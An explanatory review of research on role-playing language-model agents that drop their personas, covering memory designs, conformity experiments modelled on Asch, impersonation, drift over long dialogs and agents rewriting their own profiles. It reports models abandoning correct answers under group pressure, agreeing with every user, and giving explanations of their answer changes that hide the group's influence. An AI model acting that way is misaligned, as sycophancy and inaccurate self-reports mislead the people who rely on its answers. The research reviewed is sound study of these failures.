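# Persona inconstancy: role-playing language models that drop their roles or act against what they say

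## What is a role-playing agent, and what would make one consistent?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies have built chatbots and assistants on such models, but a model can also continue a text in the voice of a detective, a teenager or an undecided voter. Researchers have used this ability to create role-playing agents, which are language models instructed to speak and act as a particular character, often with a memory and a set of possible actions. The description of the character is called a persona. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts personas into three kinds: demographic personas, based on what is statistically typical of a group; well-known figures; and individualized personas, developed from a user's own conversations with the system. Simulating a population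 mostly requires demographic personas.

Persona inconstancy is any failure of an agent to keep the identity, opinions or dispositions of its persona. It matters most when many agents interact. If a simulated voter switches parties because the model mixed up the speakers, researchers can't use the simulated election to learn how real voters behave.

One invented persona, a cautious 68-year-old retired nurse, will serve as an example. "She answers" is shorthand for a model producing text based on her description.

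### How a model plays a person

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | all tokens so far), where a token is a word or a piece of one. Software draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. To have the model play the nurse, a researcher puts a passage in front of the conversation: "You are a retired nurse aged 68. You are careful with your money and your health." If the next question is about buying shares in a start-up, a likely continuation is something a cautious retired nurse might say. According to the survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), this is the predominant method, and part of its appeal is that it needs no extra training.

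The prompt leaves many details of the character unspecified. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has to "think of" an object. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without choosing an object at the start. If the player asks it to regenerate the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, the nurse's prompt does not mention a sister. If someone asks about one, the model will answer, and in a fresh conversation it may answer differently. Within a single conversation, the earlier answer stays in the text and makes later answers more likely to agree with it.

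That text must fit in the context window, which is all the text a model can refer to when it produces its next words. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens it to a working memory. The persona prompt and every message count towards it, and each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. Several of the company's current models have room for a million tokens, so a persona of fifty words may sit at the top of a transcript a thousand times as long. The same page says that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the conversation can also extend or overwrite the brief opening description.

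Replies also depend on chance. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model draws each token. Suppose that at temperature 1 the nurse refuses to lend a neighbour £500 with probability 0.7 and agrees with probability 0.3. At temperature 0.5 the probability of refusal rises to about 0.84, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 0.60. Near zero, the model gives the most likely answer almost every time, although Anthropic's *Glossary* cautions that even at zero identical inputs can give different outputs. Experimenters can't adjust the temperature of some newer models. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to various companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Because each reply is a single draw, asking the nurse several times gives a better idea of her opinion than asking once.

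Most models in everyday use have also gone through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that the first stage of training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, the nurse is a second role on top of the Assistant, whose habits may show through. Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI*, worried that models would introduce themselves "as a language model", one such habit, and wrote their instructions to suppress it.

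### Memory, reflection and action

A character who lives through several days, meets people and has to decide what to do next needs more than the prompt and transcript that are enough for an interview. Most later work starts from the design in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). *Generative Agents* placed 25 characters in Smallville, a small town in the style of The Sims, and ran them on an early ChatGPT model. A full record of each character's experience did not fit into that model's context window, and the paper argues that the record could distract the model even where it would fit. The software therefore keeps the record outside the model and picks out what the model needs at each moment.

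Each character begins as a one-paragraph description. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores the pieces as the first items in a memory stream, a running list in plain English that records when each item was created and last used. If the nurse had lived in Smallville, her first items would have included "worked on a surgical ward" and "dislikes taking risks". The software then adds everything the character does or notices to the list.

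When the model has to produce her next move, the software scores every item:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the software last retrieved the item, so after a week without retrieval it is about 0.43. The language model rates the item's importance from 1 to 10 when the item enters the list (brushing one's teeth is a 1). For relevance, the software turns the item and the present situation into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and measures how closely their directions match. It rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them with equal weight, and puts as many of the top-scoring items into the prompt as will fit.

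Suppose a neighbour invites the nurse for a walk on an icy morning. Her memory of breakfast might score 1.0 for recency and 0.1 on each of the other two measures, for a total of 1.2. An old memory of a broken hip might score 0.1 for recency and 0.9 on each of the others, for a total of 1.9, so it goes into the prompt first. She will probably decline because the prompt includes that memory. If the retrieval had missed it, the same persona might have accepted.

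Reflection adds broader statements to the list. The software starts a reflection when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day in Smallville. It shows the model the latest 100 items and asks which three high-level questions they could answer. It then retrieves items for each question and asks the model for insights, such as "She is afraid of falling", along with the items that support them. The software adds these insights to the list, and later reflections can build on them.

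The stream also holds plans. The model outlines the day in five to eight parts, divides these into hours, and then divides the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Park and colleagues show why plans are needed with the example of a student, Klaus. Without a plan, the model would have him eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one.

All of this runs in a loop. At each step, the software writes what the character can perceive into her stream and prompts the model to decide whether she should continue with her plan or react. If she reacts, the model rewrites the plan from that moment on. If the reaction is to speak to someone, the model generates the dialogue from what each character has stored about the other. A game server carries out the action, other characters perceive it, and the software adds it to their streams.

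In this design, the persona is only the oldest part of a growing record. Park and colleagues intended this. They call the initial memories starting points and expect a character's summary and behaviour to evolve with experience. But the loop has no check to distinguish a character who has learned something from one who has become inconsistent.

### What researchers do with simulated societies

A simulated society consists of many role-playing agents that researchers let interact in order to study a collective outcome. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) gives the usual reason for using one, which is that the agents stand in for people where real experiments would be costly, slow or ethically constrained. Older simulations used agents that followed a handful of hand-written rules. With a language model, the agents can talk and researchers can describe them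 in ordinary English.

In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) review the platforms now in use. One of them, GATSim, simulates urban traffic with agents that plan their day's travel within the constraints of a transport network. A planner might use such a model to ask who would change route if a bridge closed, and whether our nurse would still drive after dark. Another, S³, simulates a social network and tracks how information, attitudes and emotions spread between users. Simulations have grown much larger since Smallville. *ABSClaw* (2026) mentions Light Society, a system that reaches more than a billion agents by combining full language models with smaller substitutes that need less computing power.

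Both examples assume that the agent planning the evening's journey still acts as the person the researcher described in the morning. Whether the outcome of such a run holds for any real society is a separate question.

### Four questions about one nurse

"Is the agent consistent?" runs together several questions, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

Persona fidelity is how closely one agent's answers match the traits assigned to it. To test the factual part, Xiao and colleagues wrote long profiles of 65 characters from television series, covering their social roles, relationships and fixed characteristics such as name and age. They then wrote about 150 multiple-choice questions on each character and scored agents by the share they answered correctly. Every question includes the option that the profile does not give enough information, which is sometimes the correct answer.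 If the nurse's profile does not mention a religion, for example, answering "Methodist" is an error. The researchers also changed single details, such as a character's age, and measured how much the score changed. A trait such as caution is harder to score than age, because no single answer proves that an agent has it.

*PICon* (2026), a method that questions an agent as an interrogator would, separates internal, external and retest consistency. An agent playing a nurse fails on internal consistency if she says that she was born in 1958 and qualified in 1970. She fails on external consistency if she names a hospital that never existed, and on retest consistency if she says she is a widow on Monday and divorced on Tuesday. What a retest measures depends on what happens before the question is repeated. Asking again in a fresh conversation mostly tests the randomness of the model's sampling.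 Asking again after two hundred turns tests for persona drift, the gradual departure from the persona as a conversation or simulation grows longer. Asking again after a group has disagreed with her tests for conformity, a change of her expressed opinion towards theirs.

Researchers can test whether a character's behaviour matches what was said about it. In a questionnaire, the nurse gives a self-report that she avoids gambling, and a researcher then gives her £100 in a game and offers her a bet. A researcher can also ask the model, outside the role, what such a nurse would do, and then have it play her. Belief-behaviour consistency is how well that stated expectation matches the play. In both cases, the statement and the behaviour come from different prompts, and nothing guarantees that they agree. A single bet is weak evidence, since cautious people sometimes gamble, so researchers run many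 characters and use a measure of association to test whether those who report more caution also stake less.

The usual measure is correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. At 1 every point lies on a rising line, at −1 every point lies on a falling line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. If caution scores predict the stakes well, the correlation between them should be strongly negative.

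Rank correlation measures only how well the order of two sets of values matches, by replacing each value with its rank and correlating the ranks. If five characters with caution scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 keep £10, £11, £13, £20 and £90 out of the bet, the order matches perfectly and the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation is only about 0.78, because the jump to £90 makes the relationship far from a straight line. Questionnaire scales have no natural unit, so often only the order of their scores can be trusted.

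To describe traits, many studies use the Big Five, the most common scheme in personality psychology: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and other negative emotion). Psychologists identified them by finding which descriptions of people tend to go together. Each trait is a scale, and questionnaires measure a person's position on it with statements such as "I make plans and stick to them". The nurse's caution is not one of the five, so a researcher would have to guess how to translate it, perhaps as high conscientiousness with some neuroticism.

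Testing a single persona, such as the nurse, cannot show whether a thousand personas differ from one another as people do. Suppose a thousand personas are assigned caution levels spread evenly from 1 to 10, and the agents' answers all fall between 6.0 and 6.9, in the right order. The correlation between assigned and expressed caution can be a perfect 1, even though none of the agents is reckless and their answers hardly vary. This is called persona collapse: agents with different personas give similar or clustered answers. To detect it, a researcher has to compare the spread of the answers, and how traits combine, with data from real people.

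### Steady agents that are wrong, and good reasons to change

An agent could pass the first three tests and still misrepresent the people it stands for. If the nurse refuses every risk, every day, in both what she says and what she does, she is perfectly consistent. But real retired nurses who call themselves cautious may ride motorcycles or lend money to their grandchildren, and a model that has only a stereotype to go on will leave that out. Chen and colleagues state that demographic personas draw on statistical stereotypes. Repeating the tests will not expose a stereotype, just as repeated weighings will not show that a bathroom scale always reads four kilos too heavy. Park and colleagues had human judges rank how believable their characters' answers were, but that does not settle the matter either, because a stereotype can be very believable.

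A changed answer is not always a failure, because people can be persuaded. If a former colleague shows the nurse good evidence that a vaccine she distrusted is safe, and she changes her mind, a measure that counts every changed answer as drift will penalize a realistic response. Whether a change is a failure depends partly on what changed. Her age and former profession should stay the same in any conversation. Her temperament might shift over years, but hardly over an afternoon, while her opinion of a vaccine may change as soon as she has a reason.

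Whether reasons were given is not a clean test, however, because people also give in to a majority that has offered none, and a model of human groups ought to reproduce some of that. The fair standard for the nurse is how often people like her change their minds in the same situation, and what they have heard when they do. Applying it requires human data, which a transcript of agents doesn't contain.

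## Do agents keep their assigned identity and opinions in a group discussion?

In experiments published in 1951 and 1956, Solomon Asch measured how often people go along with a group that is wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) summarizes the procedure. Asch put one real participant in a room with seven to nine people who were secretly working for him. Everyone looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. On the trials that counted, Asch's helpers answered first and all named the same wrong line. Participants went along with them about 32% of the time, although the right answer was obvious. When one helper gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%.

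Anyone who simulates a committee with language models would want some members to give in to a majority, and far fewer to do so once they have an ally.

### Five agents and a question about Ukraine

*Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) tested agents whose personas were nationalities. The agents ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. Their questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of surveys on world affairs from many countries. One question was whether the European Union should admit Ukraine in the next ten years.

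The researchers first gave each agent a nationality and asked it the question in private. They compared its answer with those of people from that country in the survey, and dropped agents whose answers did not fit. Then they put five of the remaining agents into a group, where a chat manager (also a program) chose who spoke next. They told some groups to debate and defend their own views, and others to collaborate. Any agent could end the discussion. The manager then summarized it and reported an answer for the whole group. Finally, an assistant asked each agent the original question again in private.

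Because of the screening, an agent that later abandoned its country's view had started with it. But some agents will have passed by chance, and those are likely to answer differently the second time regardless of what the other agents argued.

To measure how divided a group was at the start, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

S = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o)

Here p(o) is the share of the group that gave answer o. In a group that split four to one, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so

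S = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits.

A unanimous group has an entropy of 0, and a group with five different answers has the maximum of 2.32 bits.

Baltaji and colleagues looked for three failures: conformity, confabulation and impersonation. An agent conforms, in their narrow sense, if it voices its teammates' opinion during the discussion but gives a different answer in private both before and afterwards. If the change lasts into the second private answer, they call it peer influence, which the usual sense of conformity also covers. An agent confabulates if its second private answer matches neither its first nor any position that came up in the discussion. It impersonates if it has one nationality but speaks as a member of another because somebody mentioned that nationality.

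### Who changed their answer

The table gives the share of agents whose second private answer differed from their first.

| Split at the start | Entropy (bits) | Agents counted | Changed after debate | Changed after collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0 | all five | 15% | 13% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 | lone dissenter | 46% | 51% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 | majority | 31% | 28% |
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 | minority | 44% | 42% |
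| 3 to 2 | 0.97 | majority | 31% | 38% |
| Five different answers | 2.32 | all five | 74% | 72% |

In debate, 46% of lone dissenters changed their answer. Conformity can't explain all of these changes, because 15% of agents in unanimous groups also changed theirs, even though nobody in those groups had initially disagreed with them. Subtracting this baseline leaves 31 points, which probably still overstates conformity. In the four-to-one groups, 31% of majority members also changed their answer, so the dissenters were only about 15 points more likely to change. Agents changed most often in groups with five different answers, where there was no majority to join.

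Baltaji and colleagues suggest that the other speakers are part of the prompt to the model, so each opinion influences the answer roughly in proportion to how often it appears. The changes of opinion could also be random, since groups tend to split on questions where the model has no firm answer. If the model has our nurse favour a proposal with probability 0.6 and otherwise oppose it, two separate answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even if nobody speaks to her in between. The researchers had no comparison group of agents that answered twice without a discussion, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

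The answers that dissenters switched to are better evidence of influence. Of the lone dissenters who changed their answer after a debate, 88% adopted the group's final answer, compared with 60% of the agents that changed theirs in unanimous groups. However, some of the survey questions offer only two answers, so an agent that changes its answer can only switch to the other one.

In this experiment, having an ally made almost no difference to whether minority agents gave way. In the three-to-two groups, where each minority member had an ally, 44% changed their answer, compared with 46% of those who stood alone. With 226 debates of one kind and 214 of the other, a gap that small could easily be chance. Asch's result would predict a much larger drop, but the comparison is loose because his participants answered aloud about something they could see, while these agents answered in private about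 matters of opinion.

The figures for conformity in the narrow sense are hard to trust. Among lone dissenters who returned to their first answer, about half had voiced a different one in the debate according to the paper's text, but 73% had according to its table. The table gives a higher figure, 84%, for members of unanimous groups who kept their answer, although nobody in their group had started with a different one. The researchers acknowledge that the assistant that summarized replies during the discussion sometimes made mistakes, which may explain part of this.

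They also found that the first speaker often opened with a different opinion from the one it had given in private, and did so more often in more divided groups. At that point it knew who was taking part but had not heard anyone speak. The researchers call this conformity to what the agent expected the others to think. It could also be another case of an undecided model giving a different answer when asked a second time.

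### Speaking as someone else

In the debate about Ukraine, the Spanish agent began a message with "As the French agent, I would like to add to the discussion". It argued at some length for admission, and a later summary in the chat credited the argument to a French agent. This kind of error matters more than a changed opinion because it leaves the record wrong about who holds which view.

Such cases were rare. Baltaji and colleagues counted them by searching the messages for phrases of the form "As an X agent" in which X did not match the agent's nationality, so they will have missed any agent that changed identity without announcing it. They report one case in 200 messages in collaboration and 0.018% in debate, or about one in 5,600, but in the discussion section they give the debate rate as one in 2,000. Confabulated answers made up 1.1% of second private answers after debate and 1.64%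 after collaboration.

These rates contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that instructions to debate increase inconstancy. Impersonation and confabulation were rarer in debate than in collaboration. Changes of opinion show no clear pattern, because lone dissenters changed less often in debate while members of the four-agent majorities changed slightly more often.

Even at a rate of one message in 200, a simulation with 25 agents each sending 40 messages a day would produce about five messages a day from agents speaking under the wrong nationality. It is unknown whether current models still do this at a similar rate, because none of the later experiments described below counted impersonations.

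### Asking again without a group

Two studies from 2026 added the comparison that the first study lacked. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without personas. The copies answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately, and the researchers kept the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered those questions twice more, once after being asked to reconsider without information about the others and once after seeing the others' answers.

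The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered without any information about the others, and 47% when they could see the others' answers. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole 47% to the group. Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as conformity only if a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and then switched to one that another copy had given. This happened in 29.3% of the cases where the copy had kept its answer, so the group does influence answers, but less than the 47% suggests. The influence isn't always harmful, since 349 of these switches corrected a wrong answer and 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

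The wording of the second request also affects how many answers change. On another set of questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, and an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%. In Baltaji and colleagues' example transcript, only the second private interview includes an instruction to think step by step. That instruction may account for some of the changes in the 2024 study.

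*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of that study with current models. Its agents had detailed Korean personas and ran on GPT-6 Sol and five other models. Six agents, three on each side of a policy question, spoke in turn for three rounds. The researchers asked each agent for its position before the debate and after every round, and kept the answers out of the conversation.

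Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. The researchers then ran the same agents in a "sealed monologue", in which each agent sees only its own earlier speeches. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same average balance of opinion as when the agents could hear one another. Hearing the others did affect individual groups, but the effect was only about a third of an agent per group of six beyond run-to-run noise, mostly on the one question that had divided the personas from the start. Repeating the private question with no speeches changed 16% of answers, so random variation explains only part of the movement. Much of the rest seems to be drift caused by the agent's own speeches, which can happen without social pressure.

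This makes the rates from 2024 harder to interpret. According to Jang and colleagues, if the nurse enters a debate opposed to nuclear power and comes out in favour of it, she might well have changed sides even if she had been talking to herself. The argument that a reader of the transcript would credit with persuading her may therefore not be what changed her position.

### Majorities that researchers write in advance

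Live discussions are hard to control because every agent's message affects the next. Most later experiments use Asch's design and give the model a list of answers that the researchers wrote. These experiments mostly leave out personas and use questions with a right answer, so they measure how easily a group can change a model's answers but don't directly show how well it stays in character.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a test of this kind built from 3,299 reasoning questions. The model first answers alone, then again after six other participants have answered. When all six gave a wrong answer, the largest models of five series, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, changed an average of 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone. The average was 31.3% when the six had answered correctly in earlier rounds before giving a wrong answer.

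In another version, the six gave wrong answers in the earlier rounds and the right answer in the last. Models then abandoned 47.2% of the answers they had got right alone. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity too, but it is better evidence of distrust, because the models gave up correct answers that the group supported.

The researchers also asked two models why they had gone along with the other agents. Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, while Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260. An agent's explanation for changing its opinion therefore doesn't reliably show whether the group influenced it.

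Later experiments have repeated the basic finding many times. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models. A unanimous group of four reversed 22.8% of correct answers on a broad test of knowledge, 54.8% on hard science questions and 71.0% on questions that ask for an obscure fact. Soffer and colleagues found a lower average of 13.3% for 12 open-weight models facing seven wrong answers, well under Asch's 32%. Language models therefore have no single rate of conformity. Hussain and Nielbo found that models gave in most often when they had no way to check the answer, and that a model's accuracy predicted its conformity but its size did not. An opinion that comes only from a persona can't be checked either, so a group may be able to change it more easily, though neither experiment tested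 this.

The most recent results come from *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026), which tested six commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers gave each model sentences with a missing word and sampled its answer to each one a hundred times to learn which words it would use on its own, and how often. They then asked it to choose between two of those words, first alone and then after other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

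All six models conformed to the group. When the model already used both words on its own, ten other participants raised the share of the less popular word by an average of 49 percentage points, ranging from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The shift was 30 points when the group chose a word that the model had never produced but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero when the word had a very different meaning. Five participants had about as much effect as ten.

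So current models are far from immune to group influence, but in this test a group could only move them towards answers they already found plausible. The task is narrow (ten sentences, none with a strictly correct answer), and choosing "bleak" over "grim" has no consequences for a model. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suspect that a group could still lead a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this. If they are right, the nurse would resist a group that told her to put her savings into a start-up, but might agree if the group first persuaded her to move them to a slightly riskier pension fund.

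### Does an ally help?

Later evidence mostly supports the 2024 finding that an ally helps a model resist a wrong majority less than it helps a person, although an ally does sometimes help. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, replacing one of the four wrong voices with a correct one lowered conformity on the knowledge test by about a third, from 22.8% to 15.3%. By comparison, Asch's participants gave in less than a fifth as often once they had an ally. In BenchForm, one dissenter made Qwen2-72B more likely to follow a wrong majority it had learned to trust.

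Soffer and colleagues' results may help explain the mixed findings. Having one ally among seven participants barely changed average conformity (13.3% without an ally and 14.1% with one), but the four largest models conformed slightly less and some of the smaller ones conformed more. As the researchers added allies, the smaller models kept following the wrong answer at similar rates until the two sides were nearly equal, and then mostly stopped. Their answers seemed to depend on how many participants took each side, whereas those of Asch's participants depended on whether anyone else disagreed at all. None of these experiments tested an ally on the newest commercial models, so those models may behave more like people.

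Soffer and colleagues also tested group labels, which personas in simulated societies usually have. In an earlier experiment, people followed a wrong majority 58% of the time if it came from their own group, 8% if it came from another group, and 32% without labels. Models conformed 13.3% of the time without labels. When told that they belonged to Group Blue, they conformed 16.4% of the time to a Blue majority and 4.2% to a Green one. Like people, the models favored their own group, but far less strongly. An ally from the other group actually raised conformity to a majority from the model's own group, to 21.4% averaged over several kinds of label.

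### Agents that agree with everyone

An agent that appears to give way in a discussion may never have adopted its persona. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes debates over a constitution in which one agent, the Hegemon, was assigned to oppose the others. With two of the six model families, the Hegemon failed to sustain this role and agreed with everyone from the start, before any pressure could have built up. This looks like conformity in a transcript, and researchers can distinguish the two only by checking the agent's position before the discussion.

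In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), human participants who discussed ethical questions with role-playing agents similarly reported that the agents seemed to agree with every opinion they raised, whatever the persona. These are impressions rather than measured rates, but they suggest that the underlying assistant's tendency to accommodate users may be a cause.

### What reduces conformity

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to think independently. In BenchForm, Weng and colleagues measured how often a model kept its correct answers in both the trust and the distrust versions of the test. Telling Llama3-70B that it was an independent thinker raised this share from 28.6% to 40.0%, and asking it to double-check its answer raised the share to 68.5%. Double-checking was less reliable for Qwen2-72B, which became more likely to follow a group it had learned to trust.

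Hussain and Nielbo showed that such instructions also make models reject more correct advice. They tested both remedies again and also measured how often a model that had started with a wrong answer accepted the right one from the group. On the knowledge test, asking models to reflect made them keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers but accept 15.3 points fewer corrections. With the independent persona, they kept 4.5 points more and accepted 9.5 points fewer. Both remedies made models less likely to change their answers without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

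Reasoning before answering did better in some cases. It cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% in experiments by Soffer and colleagues. Hussain and Nielbo found that it helped models both resist wrong answers and accept right ones, but only in subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer itself. The nurse can't work out her opinion of a bypass this way, so the benefit may not carry over to personas.

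The most direct evidence on persona agents comes from Jang and colleagues, who tested a simpler measure. In all six models, far fewer agents changed sides when the researchers restated each agent's starting position in one line. This worked as well as having the agent argue for its position in an opening speech. It also worked when the researchers had assigned the position instead of taking it from the agent's own answer, which suggests that the agents were staying consistent with the text in their context more than with their characters.

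A researcher can therefore keep the nurse's opinion from changing during a debate by reminding her of it, but the reminder could also stop her from changing her mind when she has good reason to.

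## How does a persona change over a long conversation, and what slows the change?

Jang and colleagues found that agents change sides in a debate even when they see only their own speeches, so a persona can weaken without group pressure. Researchers have measured this persona drift in conversations between two speakers and in simulations where agents can edit their own written profiles.

### Drift within eight rounds

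In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave each of two copies of the same chatbot its own instruction, such as always replying in French, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. Afterward, the researchers returned to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question (for example, what to do in London as a tourist) and had the copy answer it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French. Because the test questions never entered the original conversation, they could not reinforce the instruction in later rounds.

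The researchers wrote 100 instructions of five kinds, and only one kind described a character. The others set a language, an answer format, a multiple-choice response or facts to remember. On average across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B, a Meta model from 2023, followed its own instruction less and less over the eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's. If the nurse talked for long enough to a chatbot told to be joyful, she would probably become more joyful herself.

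Li and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. When the model computes the next token, each of its many attention heads gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the instruction is

π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,n)

where n is the number of tokens in the instruction and α(t,i) is the weight of token i when the text is t tokens long. If a head spread its attention evenly, a persona of 50 tokens would get 10% of the weight in a transcript of 500 tokens and 1% in a transcript of 5,000.

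In twelve conversations with a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, however, the share of attention on the instruction stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The researchers explain this with a simplified model in which each token is an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Under their assumptions, the tokens that the model writes stay close to a narrow cone around the instruction's tokens, while the partner's tokens can point elsewhere and widen the cone. They prove that if the partner's tokens pointed in random directions, the cone would almost certainly fill the whole space after slightly more than four times as many tokens as the space has dimensions. For LLaMA2-chat-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, this would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times its context window. The proof shows how attention could decay, but it can't explain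 the amount of drift within eight rounds.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed attention decay and drift occurring together. To test whether one causes the other, they developed split-softmax, which raises the instruction's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. They compared split-softmax with repeating the instruction before the partner's messages, and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference.

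All three methods made the model follow its instruction better but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax did at least as well as the other two methods overall, though repetition worked better late in the conversation. Split-softmax requires access to the model's internal computation, which companies don't give to users of commercial models. The result is consistent with the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because emphasizing an instruction would probably help regardless of what had weakened it.

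### Three scores for one conversation

Scoring whether the nurse is still the same person is harder than checking whether an answer is in French, which a program can do easily. The result depends on what researchers compare her words with. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines three scores, all of which use a second language model as a judge.

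Agreement with the persona is the share of her lines that fit her description. Agreement with earlier lines is the share of her lines, starting with the second, that don't contradict anything she has said before. For the third score, the judge reads the conversation up to each line and answers the same set of questions about her, such as whether she is careful with money. The score is the share of these answers that match her description.

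Suppose the nurse makes six remarks to a neighbour, and the only question for the third score is whether she is careful with money.

| What she says | Fits her persona | Fits her earlier remarks | Still seems careful with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her savings are in a building society | yes | – | yes |
| Her sister Joan tells her to spend more | yes | yes | yes |
| She never had a sister | yes | no | yes |
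| She has just put half her savings into her nephew's start-up | no | yes | no |
| He expects to double her money by Christmas | yes | yes | no |
| She is having her flu jab on Friday | yes | yes | no |
| **Score** | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Her persona doesn't mention a sister, so only the second score reflects that contradiction. The investment lowers the first score once but the third for the rest of the conversation, because the judge rereads it each time.

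The scores also differed in the researchers' own conversations of 10 to 60 turns, in which three small open-weight models played a student, a patient in therapy and a chat partner. As a chat partner, Llama-8B almost never contradicted its earlier lines (0.99), but only 62% of its lines fitted the persona, and the third score was 0.75. An agent can get a perfect score for not contradicting itself if it drops its persona early and then stays the same.

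A persona that holds in one kind of task may not hold in another. Llama-8B kept to its persona best as a student (0.82) and worst as a chat partner, while Mistral-7B was worst as a student (0.73) and best as a chat partner (0.96).

The judge is a weak point in this method. In the chat conversations, it agreed with human raters on 75% of verdicts about the persona and 94% of verdicts about earlier lines, but on only 50% of verdicts for the third score, about what chance would give. The human raters did not agree very well with one another either. How well they agreed is unclear because, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average is 0.063 in the paper's text but 0.303 in its table.

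### Agents under interrogation

An ordinary conversation may never touch on the details that would show a character's story to be inconsistent. In *PICon*, a program first asks ten questions about basic facts such as year of birth and occupation. It then asks forty follow-up questions that build on the answers, and repeats the first ten. *PICon* tested eight groups of ten personas this way, along with 63 real people.

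The internal consistency score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of the share of questions that received a real answer (a) and the share of answers that contradicted nothing earlier (b). It is low if either share is low, so an agent can't score well by dodging questions. People averaged 0.90, and the best group of agents averaged 0.81.

Most of the gap came from agents dodging questions. In five of the eight groups, the agents contradicted themselves less often than people did, but they gave real answers to only 20% to 71% of the questions on average, compared with 86% for people. If the test had counted only contradictions, these agents would have scored as more consistent than people.

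When the program repeated the opening questions, most groups were about as consistent as people, as expected, since their first answers were still in the context window. In three groups, basic facts changed, and one agent changed its year of birth from 1999 to 1944. When asked the same questions in a fresh conversation, the five groups that relied on prompts, in some cases with retrieved text, gave matching answers 79% to 92% of the time. The two groups that ran on specially trained models did so only 31% and 59% of the time. An agent can therefore be unstable before a conversation changes it, and a researcher who tests it only at the end will mistake this instability for drift.

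### Agents that rewrite their own personas

In simulations where agents have a memory, a persona can also change because the agent edits it. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where they needed water to survive. Each agent had a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a second copy that it could revise. As in Smallville, the software started a reflection once the importance of new memories passed a threshold. The software then showed the model both profiles and prompted it to decide whether the character had changed.

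Over nine runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another, Hale, revised its profile five times without completing a single trade and eventually described itself as capable of self-deception.

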